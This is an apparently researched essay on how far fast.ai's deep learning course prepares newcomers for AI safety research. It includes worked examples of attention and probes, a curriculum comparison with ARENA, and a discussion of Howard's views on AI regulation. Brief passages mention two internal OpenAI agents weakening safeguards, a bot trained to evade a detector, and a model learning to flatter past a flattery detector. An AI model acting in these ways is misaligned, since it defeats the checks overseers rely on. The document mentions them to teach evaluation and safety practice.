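Forum views suggest that people who stop tend to do so before the middle. In *Part 2 2022/23*, the lesson 9 thread has 20,078 views, lesson 12 has 7,407 and lesson 16 has 3,521. Views hardly fall after that, with 2,959 for lesson 25. Views are a crude measure, and many people must have opened the first thread out of curiosity. Still, a safety learner following the official order might well give up before lesson 16, which is one of the most useful to her.

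She can avoid this by taking the lessons selectively:

| Lessons | Subject | Suggestion for a safety learner |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Overview of Stable Diffusion | Skip |
| 10 | Diffusion papers, then the from-scratch rule | Start 54 minutes in |
| 11 | DiffEdit, then matrix multiplication | Start 59 minutes in |
| 12 | Mean shift clustering, a way to group similar data points | Skim for practice with tensors |
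| 13–14 | Backpropagation, modules, optimisers, data loading | Take in full |
| 15 | Autoencoders | Skim |
| 16–17 | miniai, hooks, activation statistics, initialisation | Take in full |
| 18 | Optimisers and ResNets | Take in full |
| 19–25 | Diffusion | Skip, apart from attention in lesson 24 |

At an average of about 1.8 hours per lesson, the recommended parts come to roughly 11 hours of video, a little over a third of the total. A researcher with less time should take lessons 13 and 16, write the two-layer backward pass herself, and then attach a hook to a small language model instead of an image classifier. A researcher who only runs evaluations on finished models can skip Part 2, because she will rarely need to calculate a gradient or change an activation.

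## How far the course goes with transformers and language models

Fast.ai covers language in one lesson of Part 1, some chapters of the book, and part of a lesson on image generation in Part 2. A graduate can attach a hook to a small language model and record its activations, but may struggle to interpret them because neither part of the course has learners build a model that generates text.

### What learners do with text

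In Lesson 4, Howard enters a Kaggle competition about US patents. Each of the 36,473 rows in the dataset has two short phrases, the patent's category, and a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for how close the phrases are in meaning. "Wood article" and "wooden article" score 1, while "abatement" and "forest region" score 0. Howard joins the phrases and the category into one string, with a marker before each part, and fine-tunes a small pretrained transformer called DeBERTa-v3 to predict the score. After one epoch, its predictions have a correlation of about 0.8 with the true scores, which rises to 0.834 by the end.

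That estimate is probably too high for new phrases. Howard keeps the lesson simple by holding back a random quarter of the rows for validation. But one of the two phrases in each row comes from a list of only 733, so nearly every phrase from that list in the validation set also appears in the training data.

DeBERTa belongs to a family of transformers that use the text on both sides of each position, unlike decoder-only transformers. Howard explains that developers pretrain such models by deleting random words and having the model fill them in (DeBERTa-v3 uses a variant of this). He also says that transformers "didn't really allow you to predict the next word", which is true of DeBERTa's family but not of transformers in general. GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose writing he shows the class an hour later, are transformers that predict the next word.

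According to *Natural Language (NLP)*, the page for lesson 4, the lesson is based partly on chapter 10 of the book. But the book's readers train recurrent networks, such as the LSTM behind ULMFiT. In a later chapter they build one from scratch, starting with a dataset of the first 10,000 numbers written out in English, and work up to AWD-LSTM, the version that Howard and Ruder used. A learner in *When will the course be available to the public?*, a forum thread about an earlier edition, particularly enjoyed that lesson. People who skip the book miss the only exercise where they would train a next-token model from random parameters.

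Lesson 24 covers attention, using a model that generates pictures of clothes. The lesson's page, *Attention & transformers*, lists self-attention, multi-headed attention and transformers. Howard flattens a 16 × 16 grid of activations into a sequence of 256 positions, applies attention to it, and then builds a complete transformer block. The sequence comes from an image, so learners never see the block process text.

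### The part that never came

Howard postponed explaining language models several times. In lesson 4 he said he would probably cover the structure of transformers in Part 2. In lesson 24 he left cross-attention, in which one sequence draws on another, for the lessons on language, which he expected to reach soon. When he put language off again in lesson 25, he said the release of GPT-4 had made him want to cover it sooner and in more depth.

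Learners in *Lesson 25 official topic* asked when the lessons on language would start. The reply was that planning had barely begun and it could take "weeks, months, or years", and more than three years later the lessons have not started.

fast.ai has published some material on language models since then. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*, turn Karpathy's video of two hours and 13 minutes into a written chapter with code. It is a good explanation of one component. Other learners in the thread recommended fast.ai's 2019 course on natural language processing, which is now badly dated, and Karpathy's own series of videos, which leads up to a small GPT.

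### Attention and the causal mask

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model multiplies the token's activations by three learned matrices to get three lists of numbers, known as its query, key and value. A dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. The larger the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, the more of the second token's value goes into the first token's output. For a whole text at once,

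output = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d + M) × V

Q, K and V have one row per token, and d is the length of each query and key. Without the division by √d, the scores would tend to grow with d, for the same reason that activations grow in a badly initialised network. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to 1.

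The causal mask, M, adds zero to the scores for the current and earlier tokens and minus infinity to the scores for later ones. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get no weight.

Suppose a model has the tokens "Your", "poem" and "is", with queries, keys and values of two numbers each:

| Token | Query | Key | Value | Weights without the mask | Weights with the mask | Output with the mask |
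|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | [1 0] | [1 0] | [2 0] | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0 | [2 0] |
| poem | [1 1] | [0 1] | [0 4] | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | [1 2] |
| is | [1 2] | [0 0] | [1 1] | 0.28, 0.58, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.58, 0.14 | [0.71 2.44] |

For "is", the dot products with the three keys are 1, 2 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 1.41 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.284, 0.576 and 0.140. The first number of the output is 0.284 × 2 + 0.576 × 0 + 0.140 × 1 = 0.71.

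The mask doesn't affect "is", which has no later tokens, but it does affect the other two. Without it, a quarter of the weight for "Your" would go to "poem", the token the model is supposed to predict at that point. The training loss would fall very low, but the model would then write nonsense, because when it generates text there is no later token to copy.

This program does the whole calculation:

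```python
import torch

Q = torch.tensor([[1., 0.], [1., 1.], [1., 2.]])
K = torch.tensor([[1., 0.], [0., 1.], [0., 0.]])
V = torch.tensor([[2., 0.], [0., 4.], [1., 1.]])

scores = Q @ K.T / 2 ** 0.5
later = torch.ones(3, 3).triu(diagonal=1).bool()
scores = scores.masked_fill(later, float("-inf"))
print(scores.softmax(dim=-1) @ V)
```

Someone who has finished lesson 24 knows all of this except the two lines that build and apply the mask. An image model doesn't need them, since every pixel can use every other pixel. Someone who has finished only Part 1 knows matrix multiplication and softmax, but not how they combine into attention.

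Real models run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. In lesson 24, Howard splits 32 channels into four heads of eight. As the class discusses, softmax tends to put most of its weight on one position, so a single head would bring in little information from the others.

Howard also has a good way to test the code. He copies the parameters of his attention layer into the one from Hugging Face's Diffusers library and confirms that both give the same output. Hugging Face has since changed that layer, but a learner has posted a fix in *Lesson 24 official topic*.

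Lesson 24 can't show learners why attention matters so much in language models. Howard never got a clear improvement from adding it to his diffusion models, where convolutions already carry information between neighbouring pixels. In a decoder-only language model, only attention moves information between tokens, so without it the model would have to predict the next token from the current one alone.

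### The residual stream

Every token has its own list of activations, which the model updates as it goes through the layers. A typical block makes two additions to the list x:

x ← x + attention(normalised x)

x ← x + feed-forward(normalised x)

Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. A diagram in a spring 2026 MIT lecture illustrates the same point by showing each token staying in a shared space as it passes through the blocks. The feed-forward layer expands each token's list, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the list again. The expanded list is typically four times as long as the original, according to *Implementing self-attention*, a Calvin University notebook for students writing a small language model. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks and 768 numbers per token, so each token's list receives 24 additions, two per block, and the feed-forward layers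 expand it to 3,072 numbers.

Each layer receives only the total, but it can still pick out one feature. According to a comment under Nanda and Smith's guide to interpretability skills, the layer in effect projects the stream onto a single direction and ignores everything at right angles to it. Suppose a token's stream is [3 4] and a layer uses the direction [0.6 0.8], so the dot product is 5. If another layer adds [−8 6], the stream becomes [−5 10]. Both numbers in the stream have changed, but the dot product is still 5 because the addition was at right angles to the direction. A researcher who looks at activations one at a time could easily miss a feature that is clear along some other direction.

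Since the stream is a sum, she can also split the model's final score for a token into contributions from each part. If the score for "great" is 6.0, the attention layer in block 9 might account for 3.5 of it, the original embedding for 0.5 and everything else for 2.0. Block 9 would then be a sensible place to try patching. The split is approximate because the model normalises the total before it calculates the score.

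Graduates of Part 2 have already built residual connections, in the ResNets of lesson 18 and the transformer block of lesson 24. Howard treats them there mainly as a way to make deep networks easier to train. It takes some practice to think of them as a shared record that every later layer can use.

### From text to tokens

Learners come away knowing more about tokenisation than about most of the other steps. Howard shows them that DeBERTa's tokeniser keeps "platypus" as one token but splits its Latin name into several, and that it replaces each token with its position in the vocabulary, such as 265 for "of". They also learn that they must use the tokeniser the model was pretrained with, because another would assign different numbers.

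Lesson 4 doesn't explain where the vocabulary comes from. GPT models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters (strictly, bytes) and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair. In the text "that hat that cat", ignoring spaces, the most common pair is "a" and "t", which occurs four times, so "at" becomes a token. The next merges are "h" with "at", which occurs three times, and "t" with "hat", which occurs twice. After these three merges, the 14 letters have become five tokens: "that", "hat", "that", "c" and "at".

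These details can affect a safety experiment. Willison (2024), in *Let's build the GPT Tokenizer*, notes that tokenisation helps explain why language models have had trouble reversing strings and doing arithmetic. Tokens also usually mark the start of a word, as Howard points out, so "A" and "A" with a space before it are different tokens. If a program scores a multiple-choice test using the probability of the wrong token, a model that can answer correctly can still get a low score.

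Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn starts and ends. The course doesn't cover these tokens, and a researcher who leaves them out will test the model on input unlike anything in its chat training.

### Next-token loss and sampling

Lesson 4's model makes one prediction per document. A decoder-only model predicts the next token at every position, and its loss is the average negative log probability it gave to the actual next token. The lecture at MIT uses the example "To date the cleverest", followed by "thinker". These four words give four training signals, because training raises the probability of "date" after "To", of "the" after "To date", and so on up to "thinker" after all four words.

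Suppose the model gives the correct words probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.3. The losses are 2.30, 0.92, 4.61 and 1.20, and the average is 2.26. A model choosing evenly among about 9.6 words (e^2.26) each time would have the same loss. About half of the total loss comes from "cleverest", the word with probability 0.01. The average doesn't show this, so a researcher who fine-tunes a model should also look at the loss for individual tokens.

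Learners already know cross-entropy loss from classifying pictures. The only new parts in training a language model are the number of predictions and the causal mask, which lets the model compute all the predictions at once by preventing each one from using later tokens.

To write text, the program turns the scores for the last position into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most programs divide the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. If "great", "good" and "flawed" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of "flawed" is 1.6% at a temperature of 0.5, 9% at 1 and 19% at 2. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks "great".

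The temperature matters when a researcher is looking for rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time at its normal temperature, she will probably miss it if she takes only a single answer at temperature zero. With 100 independent samples at the normal temperature, she has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and she needs about 300 to reach 95%. The book generates a few film reviews at a chosen temperature, but learners never write a loop that samples text. They don't have to think about sampling with a picture classifier, which gives the same answer for the same picture every time.

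### Pictures, tables and open-ended answers

Because the course includes little text, learners miss more about how to measure a model's output than about the mechanics. Its image and tabular examples have definite answers, such as whether a photograph shows a grizzly bear or whether a passenger survived the Titanic. Even in the patent competition, where people could disagree about whether two phrases deserve 0.5 or 0.75, the organisers had settled every score before Howard started, so he only had to compare two columns of numbers.

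Suppose a user asks a chat model whether their poem is good, and it replies that the rhythm is lovely but the last verse feels rushed. Whether that is flattery depends on the poem. A researcher has to define flattery precisely enough for another person or a judge model to apply the definition, then measure how often their judgments match hers. She may find that her definition doesn't separate flattery from politeness and have to start again. For many safety questions, this work is the research, and the course can't prepare learners for it with examples that already have answers.

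Checking the data also takes longer for text than for images. A learner can spot a bad crop among 64 bear photos in a few seconds. 64 replies of 500 tokens each come to roughly 24,000 words, which take over an hour and a half to read.

Lesson 4 also gives advice about input format that doesn't apply to evaluating a finished chat model. When a student asks how to choose the markers and the order of the fields, Howard answers that the choice is arbitrary and hardly matters. That is true of a model he is about to fine-tune, since it can adapt to whatever format he picks. A researcher who evaluates a finished chat model doesn't train it on her format, so a change in wording may change the answers, and she should try several wordings before drawing a conclusion. Howard's warning that transformers struggle with documents of over 2,000 words is out of date.

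The course's examples are still a reasonable choice. Image models train quickly and their mistakes are easy to see, which suits a beginner who is learning what a loss is. Howard also recommends classification as the best place to start with text, and safety researchers often use classifiers. A researcher could label 500 replies as refusals or answers, fine-tune DeBERTa on them as in lesson 4, and then sort a million replies for much less than a large judge model would cost.

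Howard ends the lesson with several minutes on misuse, including the risk that bots could take over online debate. When people tell him that software will detect the bots, he replies that he could easily defeat a detector by adding it to the loss and training until the bot passed. The same thing can happen by accident if the researcher trains a model to score low on her flattery detector, because the model may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. She should keep a second detector, or human readers, out of training.

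### What carries over

#### Embeddings

In lesson 7, learners give every user and film a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and predict a rating from the dot product of the two. If a user has [2 1] and a film has [1.5 −1], the dot product is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−1) = 2. The numbers are random at first, and gradient descent adjusts them until the predictions fit. Learners don't label films as old or violent, but the numbers can come to represent such qualities because they help to predict ratings.

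A language model starts in much the same way. It looks up an embedding for each token, and GPT-2 adds another for the token's position. At the end, it scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the model's final activations with a list of numbers for that token. Unlike a film's embedding, which is the same for every viewer, a token's activations change with the surrounding text. The word "bank" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about rivers and one about loans, but the layers then produce different activations for it in each.

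#### Probes

The first model in lesson 5 multiplies each of a passenger's details by a coefficient, adds up the results and predicts survival. Howard later passes the total through a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With activations in place of passenger details, the same program is a linear probe:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

If the activations are 1.2, −0.5 and 2.0, the weights are 1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the bias b is −1, the weighted sum plus b is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73. A learner who has written the Titanic training loop can train a probe for flattery in an afternoon.

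Overfitting is a much bigger danger than with the passengers because there are many more columns. With 768 activations and 400 labelled answers, a linear probe can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its training accuracy is uninformative. The researcher should test the probe on topics she held back, and train another on shuffled labels to see what score chance produces. Even a probe that passes both tests shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, she has to change the activations.

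### The course beside ARENA

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) trains people for technical safety work, so its curriculum is a useful guide to what the fast.ai course leaves out. ARENA planned its ninth programme for 5 October to 6 November 2026 in London, with about 30 participants and an optional first week on the fundamentals of deep learning. Participants do about eight hours of reading and exercises beforehand. The table compares the programme's planned curriculum with both parts of the fast.ai course, including the topics listed in *Part 2 overview*.

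| ARENA 9.0 | Practical Deep Learning for Coders |
|---|---|
| **Before the start** (about 8 hours) | |
| PyTorch, einops, linear algebra | Covered, though einops only in lesson 24 |
| **Optional first week** | |
| PyTorch basics; backpropagation; optimisers | Covered in detail |
| Convolutional and residual networks | Covered in detail |
| Hyperparameter search with Weights and Biases | Tracks experiments with the same tool |
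| GANs and VAEs, two kinds of generative model | VAEs only |
| **Transformers and interpretability** | |
| Build, train and sample from GPT-2 | Attention and a transformer block, but no mask, text or sampling |
| TransformerLens | PyTorch hooks only |
| In-context learning, induction heads, indirect object identification | Not covered |
| Steering vectors and linear probes | Not covered, but learners have the programming skills |
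| Pragmatic interpretability | Not covered |
| **Reinforcement learning** | |
| Fundamentals and policy gradients | Not covered |
| Training on human feedback or verifiable rewards | Not covered |
| LoRA and GRPO | Not covered |
| **Model evaluations** | |
| Build benchmarks and evaluation pipelines | Validation sets and metrics for fixed labels |
| Use models to write evaluations | Not covered |
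| Build language-model agents and draw out their abilities | Not covered |
| AI control and case studies | Not covered |
| **Final project** | |
| One week of supervised research | Kaggle entries and the DiffEdit homework |

Part 2 covers most of the optional week, in far more depth than ARENA can in five days, but almost none of the three weeks after it. A learner who watches all 30 hours of Part 2 therefore finishes close to where ARENA's main programme begins. (GRPO, the method from the earlier flattery example, favours replies that beat their group's average. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users.)

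She doesn't need to go that far before applying. ARENA asks for good Python, some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and a considered view of how the applicant could contribute to safety. Participants who clearly know the first week's material can skip that week, though ARENA recommends that everyone attend. Most people who want the training won't get one of the 30 places, but ARENA publishes its materials for anyone to use at their own pace and runs a Slack group where people can find study partners.

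### A short bridge to language models

A graduate of the course can reach a first small experiment in three steps. None of them requires the diffusion lessons or reinforcement learning, so she can put off either one until a project needs it.

#### Practise with einops and einsum

Nanda and Smith warn that most of beginners' trouble with PyTorch comes from rearranging and multiplying tensors. They strongly recommend einops, a library for rearranging tensors, and einsum, a PyTorch function for multiplying them. Both let the programmer describe dimensions by name or letter.

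Ordinary reshaping can go wrong without an error. Suppose two tokens have the activations [1 2] and [3 4], and one head should get the first number of each token (1 and 3) while another gets the second (2 and 4). A plain `reshape(2, 2, 1)` produces a tensor of the right shape, but one head gets 1 and 2 and the other gets 3 and 4, so each head processes two halves of one token as if they were two tokens. The einops instruction `rearrange(x, "token (head d) -> head token d", head=2)` puts the numbers in the right place, and anyone who reads it can see what it does.

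The einsum instruction for attention scores is `einsum("bqhd,bkhd->bhqk", Q, K)`. The letter d appears in both inputs but not in the output, so PyTorch multiplies Q and K along that dimension and sums the results. The output has one score for each combination of text, head, query and key.

Lesson 24 is good for practice. Whitaker suggests taking an existing attention layer, replacing each reshape or transpose with the equivalent einops instruction, and checking after every change that the output stays the same.

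#### Write GPT-2 from scratch, with tests

Next, the guide has learners fill in the missing parts of GPT-2 in a template notebook that goes with Nanda's video tutorials. They write the code without copying and pasting, and tests in the notebook check it. Nanda and Smith say that anyone who can do this has a basically full understanding of the transformer architecture. Because interpretability research mainly concerns decoder-only models, they also advise learners to ignore most material on other kinds of transformer.

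She should add this test of the mask if the notebook lacks it. She runs the model on a sentence, changes the last token and runs it again. If the outputs at any earlier position change by more than tiny rounding differences, the mask is wrong.

People who find GPT-2 too big a jump can start with the notebook from Calvin University, where they fill in the blanks of a small model trained on children's stories. Each character is a token ("O" is 79, "n" is 110), so they can leave tokenisation until later.

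#### Replicate something small

Induction heads, one of the topics in ARENA's week on transformers, make a good first interpretability project. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Okafor" appeared earlier in the text and "Mrs" appears again, the head attends to "Okafor" and raises its probability as the next word.

To find induction heads in GPT-2, the learner picks 50 tokens at random, repeats the sequence, and measures the loss on each copy. On the first copy, no model can average a loss below 10.8, the natural logarithm of GPT-2's vocabulary size (50,257), because the tokens are random. On the second copy, a model with induction heads should do far better. She then looks for heads that put most of their weight 49 positions back, on the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and uses hooks to set those heads'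 outputs to zero. The loss on the second copy should rise much more than when she zeroes the same number of other heads, chosen at random.

Someone more interested in behaviour can replicate an evaluation instead. ARENA's participants build a multiple-choice benchmark and run it with Inspect, but a learner can begin with an existing benchmark and an open model that has a published score on it. If the published score is 62% on 500 questions, anything from about 58% to 66% is a reasonable match. A score of 25% on questions with four options would mean the model is doing no better than guessing, and the first things to check are missing turn markers and the space before the "A".

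## How much of the course to take: career guides, learners and hours

A programmer who wants to look for induction heads or replicate an evaluation could skip fast.ai and start with a language model. Since 2022, advice for people entering AI safety has moved toward this approach. Some advisers give no reason, and those who do mostly have one kind of research in mind.

### What career guides recommend

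Career guidance for newcomers to AI safety around 2022 recommended learning Python, then taking a machine learning course, then replicating some papers. Practical Deep Learning for Coders was the default course, with others from Google, Stanford and New York University as alternatives. The guidance gave no reason for the choice.

Nanda and Smith were less keen on fast.ai, calling it a good introduction that takes a fair bit more effort than necessary. They recommended Karpathy's video on building a small neural network, then still new, to anyone who wanted most of the benefit for much less work. They gave this advice because they think people wildly overestimate the skills the field requires, and that learners improve fastest by writing code and engaging with research ideas. The only PyTorch goal they set is a linear regression that runs on a GPU.

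fast.ai doesn't appear in 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a June 2025 list of 67 resources from an organisation that gives career advice. The courses on the list are ARENA's curriculum, BlueDot Impact's alignment course, Karpathy's Zero to Hero series, Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and Google's machine learning course. 80,000 Hours chose the resources its advisers most often recommend and calls the list noncomprehensive. It gives no reason for leaving anything out, so the omission isn't a verdict on fast.ai.

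By September 2025 Nanda was advising people who want to do interpretability research to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics, and then start a series of projects of one to five days each. Nanda assumes they already know basic Python and introductory machine learning. The basics include writing a simple transformer and learning a few techniques, such as activation patching and linear probes, well enough to code them on a small model. Nanda recommends moving on to projects this soon because they show people what they don't know and give them a reason to learn it. Nanda often sees academics make the mistake of reading papers for months before writing any code.

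This is close to fast.ai's own argument for top-down teaching. Howard and Thomas want learners to work on complete projects from the first day. For a safety researcher, a complete project is an experiment on a language model, so the same argument supports leaving the course early to run one.

Nanda's limit suits independent interpretability research best. Most industry labs expect much stronger engineering skills, as Nanda acknowledges, because researchers there share a large codebase with hundreds of colleagues. Someone who plans to train many models will also use more of what fast.ai teaches than someone who mainly studies activations.

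### What learners report

Jay Bailey was halfway through the course when the Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, agreed to pay for several months of study. Bailey had been a software engineer for three and a half years and had no machine learning experience beyond the course. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, Bailey reports planning 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managing about 20, or about 430 hours over five months. In that time Bailey reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, built a transformer from scratch and completed about 75% of a safety bootcamp's curriculum. Bailey also got into SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

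Bailey found tutors and early feedback on the study plan very useful, but gives most weight to switching to transformers, where the field was moving, instead of going deeper into reinforcement learning as planned. Without that switch, Bailey probably wouldn't have got into the programme. Bailey mentions fast.ai only as a course half finished beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed.

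Bailey had expected to need a full linear algebra course before using PyTorch, but this turned out to be "very far from true". Linear algebra did help later with transformers. In a follow-up, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey describes spending a lot of time at SERI MATS on mathematics for ambitious theoretical work that didn't suit a software engineer. This supports fast.ai's approach of teaching code before mathematics, although one engineer's experience is weak evidence.

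Experience with ordinary software evidently doesn't replace practice with tensors. A Swift developer who writes as deco joined ARBOx, which consists of a week of prerequisites and two weeks of training in Oxford. In pair programming, deco was often the weaker partner, trying to remember basic PyTorch syntax while colleagues drew on postgraduate study or careers in machine learning.

Other people take only a small part of the course. One learner wrote a tutorial on image classifiers for people interested in AI safety, drawing mostly on the first two lessons. The tutorial warns that an image search for malignant skin tumours returns mainly images of fair skin, so a classifier trained on the results would work much worse for people with darker skin.

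Accounts like these come mostly from people who succeeded. Suppose 200 software engineers start with fast.ai, another 200 go straight to transformers, and ten from each group get into a research programme. If the first ten write about it, readers will find ten success stories that begin with fast.ai, even though the course made no difference. People who gave up after two lessons because the course seemed a detour have little reason to write about it. Howard's reports of former learners who published papers or joined well-known labs have the same weakness.

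An outcome study would have to follow people with similar backgrounds from the start, and preferably assign them to a course at random. It would need over 400 people in each group to reliably distinguish a 10% success rate from a 5% one. fast.ai would find this hard to organise because it doesn't register its learners.

### Hours for three kinds of reader

Mukobi (2022), in *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, divides the path to original safety research into seven levels and estimates at least 100 to 200 hours of focused work for each. That adds up to 700 to 1,400 hours, or 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. Mukobi calls the estimate very rough and was not yet working as a safety research engineer when making it.

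Most of fast.ai's material belongs to two of these levels, machine learning and deep learning, which together would take 200 to 400 hours. Learners train and evaluate a simple network at the machine learning level. At the deep learning level, they write backpropagation from scratch and complete one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each. A separate level covers transformers.

For the 2019 edition, Howard suggested about ten hours of assignments per lesson. At that rate, the eight numbered lessons of the current Part 1 would take about 92 hours, including the videos. Few safety learners need all of them. The table gives rough time budgets for three readers, with two hours for each lesson where the reader only works through the notebook.

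| | Software engineer | Mathematician who codes little | Beginner programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | Nothing | About 100 hours of Python | 100–200 hours of Python |
| Take in full | 3–6, 13, 16 | 1, 2, 4–6, second halves of 10 and 11, 13, 14, 16 | 1–7 |
| Notebook only | 1, 2 | 3 | None |
| Skip | 7, 8, rest of Part 2 | 7, 8, rest of Part 2 | 8, all of Part 2 |
| Practice per full lesson | 5 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |
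| Total for the course | About 45 hours | About 90 hours | About 80 hours |
| Stop when she can | Write the lesson 5 loop from an empty file and find a bug that someone else has planted in it | Write a backward pass that matches PyTorch's gradients for layer sizes she hasn't used before | Train a model on data she collected, beat a simple baseline and explain the worst mistakes |

#### The software engineer

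She probably knows how to put a program on the web, so in lesson 2 she needs only the part about cleaning data. Before she starts, she can try the linear regression that Nanda and Smith suggest. If she gets it running on a GPU in an evening and can explain each line, she can skip lesson 3 as well. Judging by deco's experience, programming for a living isn't enough reason to skip the tensor practice in lessons 13 and 16. But if she only wants to evaluate finished models, she can leave out both lessons, which brings the total down to about 30 hours.

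#### The mathematician

She could derive the gradients of a two-layer network on paper before lesson 13, so her test has to be in code. She will have difficulty with files, error messages and tensor shapes. Downloading and cleaning pictures in lesson 2 is good practice with files and error messages. The from-scratch lessons in Part 2 suit her especially well, because she can learn to program using mathematics she already understands. She may be tempted to read more theory first, which Bailey came to think unnecessary.

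#### The beginner

fast.ai asks for a year of coding experience, and a beginner who ignores this will spend most of her time on Python instead of neural networks. Mukobi's level for software engineering is a good preparation. It includes Python to the standard of an introductory university course, the command line, Git (a tool for tracking changes to code) and unit tests. She should then take the lessons in order, since a working model in the first week may help her keep going. Part 2 can wait until she has built a small transformer, and she may never need it.

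Someone who uses up her hours and fails the test should repeat the lesson that prepares for it instead of watching the next video, which is easier but won't fix the problem.

#### How the budgets compare

All three totals are far below Mukobi's 200 to 400 hours, partly because his two levels include calculus, probability, linear algebra and separate projects. Mukobi thinks many engineers can spend much less time on the mathematics, for instance by taking only the first few sections of each course.

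After the course, a learner also needs some knowledge of safety research itself. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free online course taken in small groups, takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. If the software engineer then spends Nanda's full 200 hours on transformers and interpretability, her total is about 275 hours before her first small project. That is 28 weeks at ten hours a week, or 14 at Bailey's pace. The mathematician needs about 420 hours, and the beginner 410 to 510.

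For the same material, Mukobi would allow the engineer 400 to 800 hours and the other two 500 to 1,000. The budgets here are low, and someone who needs 50% more time would still be within Mukobi's range. Estimates for later stages vary even more. A commenter on Mukobi's guide was surprised by its target of 10 to 20 hours for reimplementing a paper, and quoted a DeepMind notice that people who could do it in a few hundred hours would likely get an interview.

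### What the course teaches about harm

Any of these readers can add the data ethics lecture for about two hours. Thomas (2021), in *11 Short Videos About AI Ethics*, divided it into separate videos, most of them 6 to 13 minutes long. Thomas, in *Ethics for Data Science*, a transcript of the lecture, begins with three cases that everyone who works in technology should know:

- A recommendation system affects its own future data, because people can only watch what it shows them. YouTube's system ended up promoting conspiracy theories, which nobody had intended.
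- Software that set health benefits in Arkansas had a bug that cut care for people with cerebral palsy or diabetes. They couldn't get an explanation or appeal, and the error came out only through a long court case.
- Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a search for her name brought up advertisements implying that she had been arrested, which she never had. She checked over 2,000 names and found that the pattern disproportionately affected African American ones.

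The book's chapter on the subject, *Data Ethics*, uses the same examples.

Thomas also describes essay-grading software that measures things like sentence length and vocabulary. The software gives high scores to gibberish with sophisticated words, and it gave African American students lower grades than expert human graders did. A researcher who uses a language model as a judge can check for both problems by giving it fluent nonsense and by comparing its scores with human ones for different groups of writers.

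Another example is a Californian database of supposed gang members, where an auditor found 42 babies under the age of one, 28 of them recorded as having admitted to being in a gang. Errors like these are obvious to anyone who looks, but as Thomas points out, they raise the question of how many believable entries are also wrong.

None of the eleven video titles mentions models that deceive their developers or escape human control. Thomas chose to concentrate on harm that is already happening. In *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course, is essential for all working*, Thomas (2020) announced a longer course with the same emphasis, on disinformation, bias, privacy, surveillance and the incentives of Silicon Valley. A learner who wants the arguments about more capable systems will have to look elsewhere, for example to BlueDot.

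### Howard on AI risk and regulation

Howard's (2023) essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* deals with catastrophic risk directly. It began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. Many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI or Google.

Howard's central argument starts from the fact that these models are general-purpose devices, like computers or pens, so nobody can guarantee that they will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a restricted service. The company's own staff would still have full access, which would give them a huge advantage if AI becomes extremely powerful. Anyone who wanted to compete would have to steal a model or train one, and Howard put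 the cost of training at around $100 million. Power would therefore end up with large companies, governments and criminals.

Howard would rather regulate what people do with models. People who cause harm would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Open models would let far more experts look for threats and work on defences. Willison quotes Howard making the same case in April 2024, with health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses.

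Howard's essay allows that AI could become extremely powerful, and most of its argument addresses that case. But Howard thought society had time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That estimate looks much too low in late 2026, when agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them.

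Howard's least convincing claim is that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones. The two OpenAI agents that weakened safeguards were internal, so rules that apply only when a company releases a product wouldn't have covered them. If Howard replied that internal work also counts as use, a regulator would have to inspect what happens inside the lab, and the distinction between use and development would protect developers much less than the essay suggests.

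The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023) called the essay's points basic truths. One of the white paper's authors agreed in a forum discussion that the paper should have said more about concentrated power, but objected that several of its authors had written about that danger.

The same author recalled a seminar where the panel asked whether Howard would still favour releasing a system that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the right to vote. Howard replied that AI is not like an atomic bomb. The author complained that this left open what the right policy would be if Howard is wrong. The objection is good because the case for openness depends on a model helping defenders at least as much as attackers, which may vary by capability. A second participant in the discussion had listened to the seminar again and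 now found Howard more persuasive than the panel.

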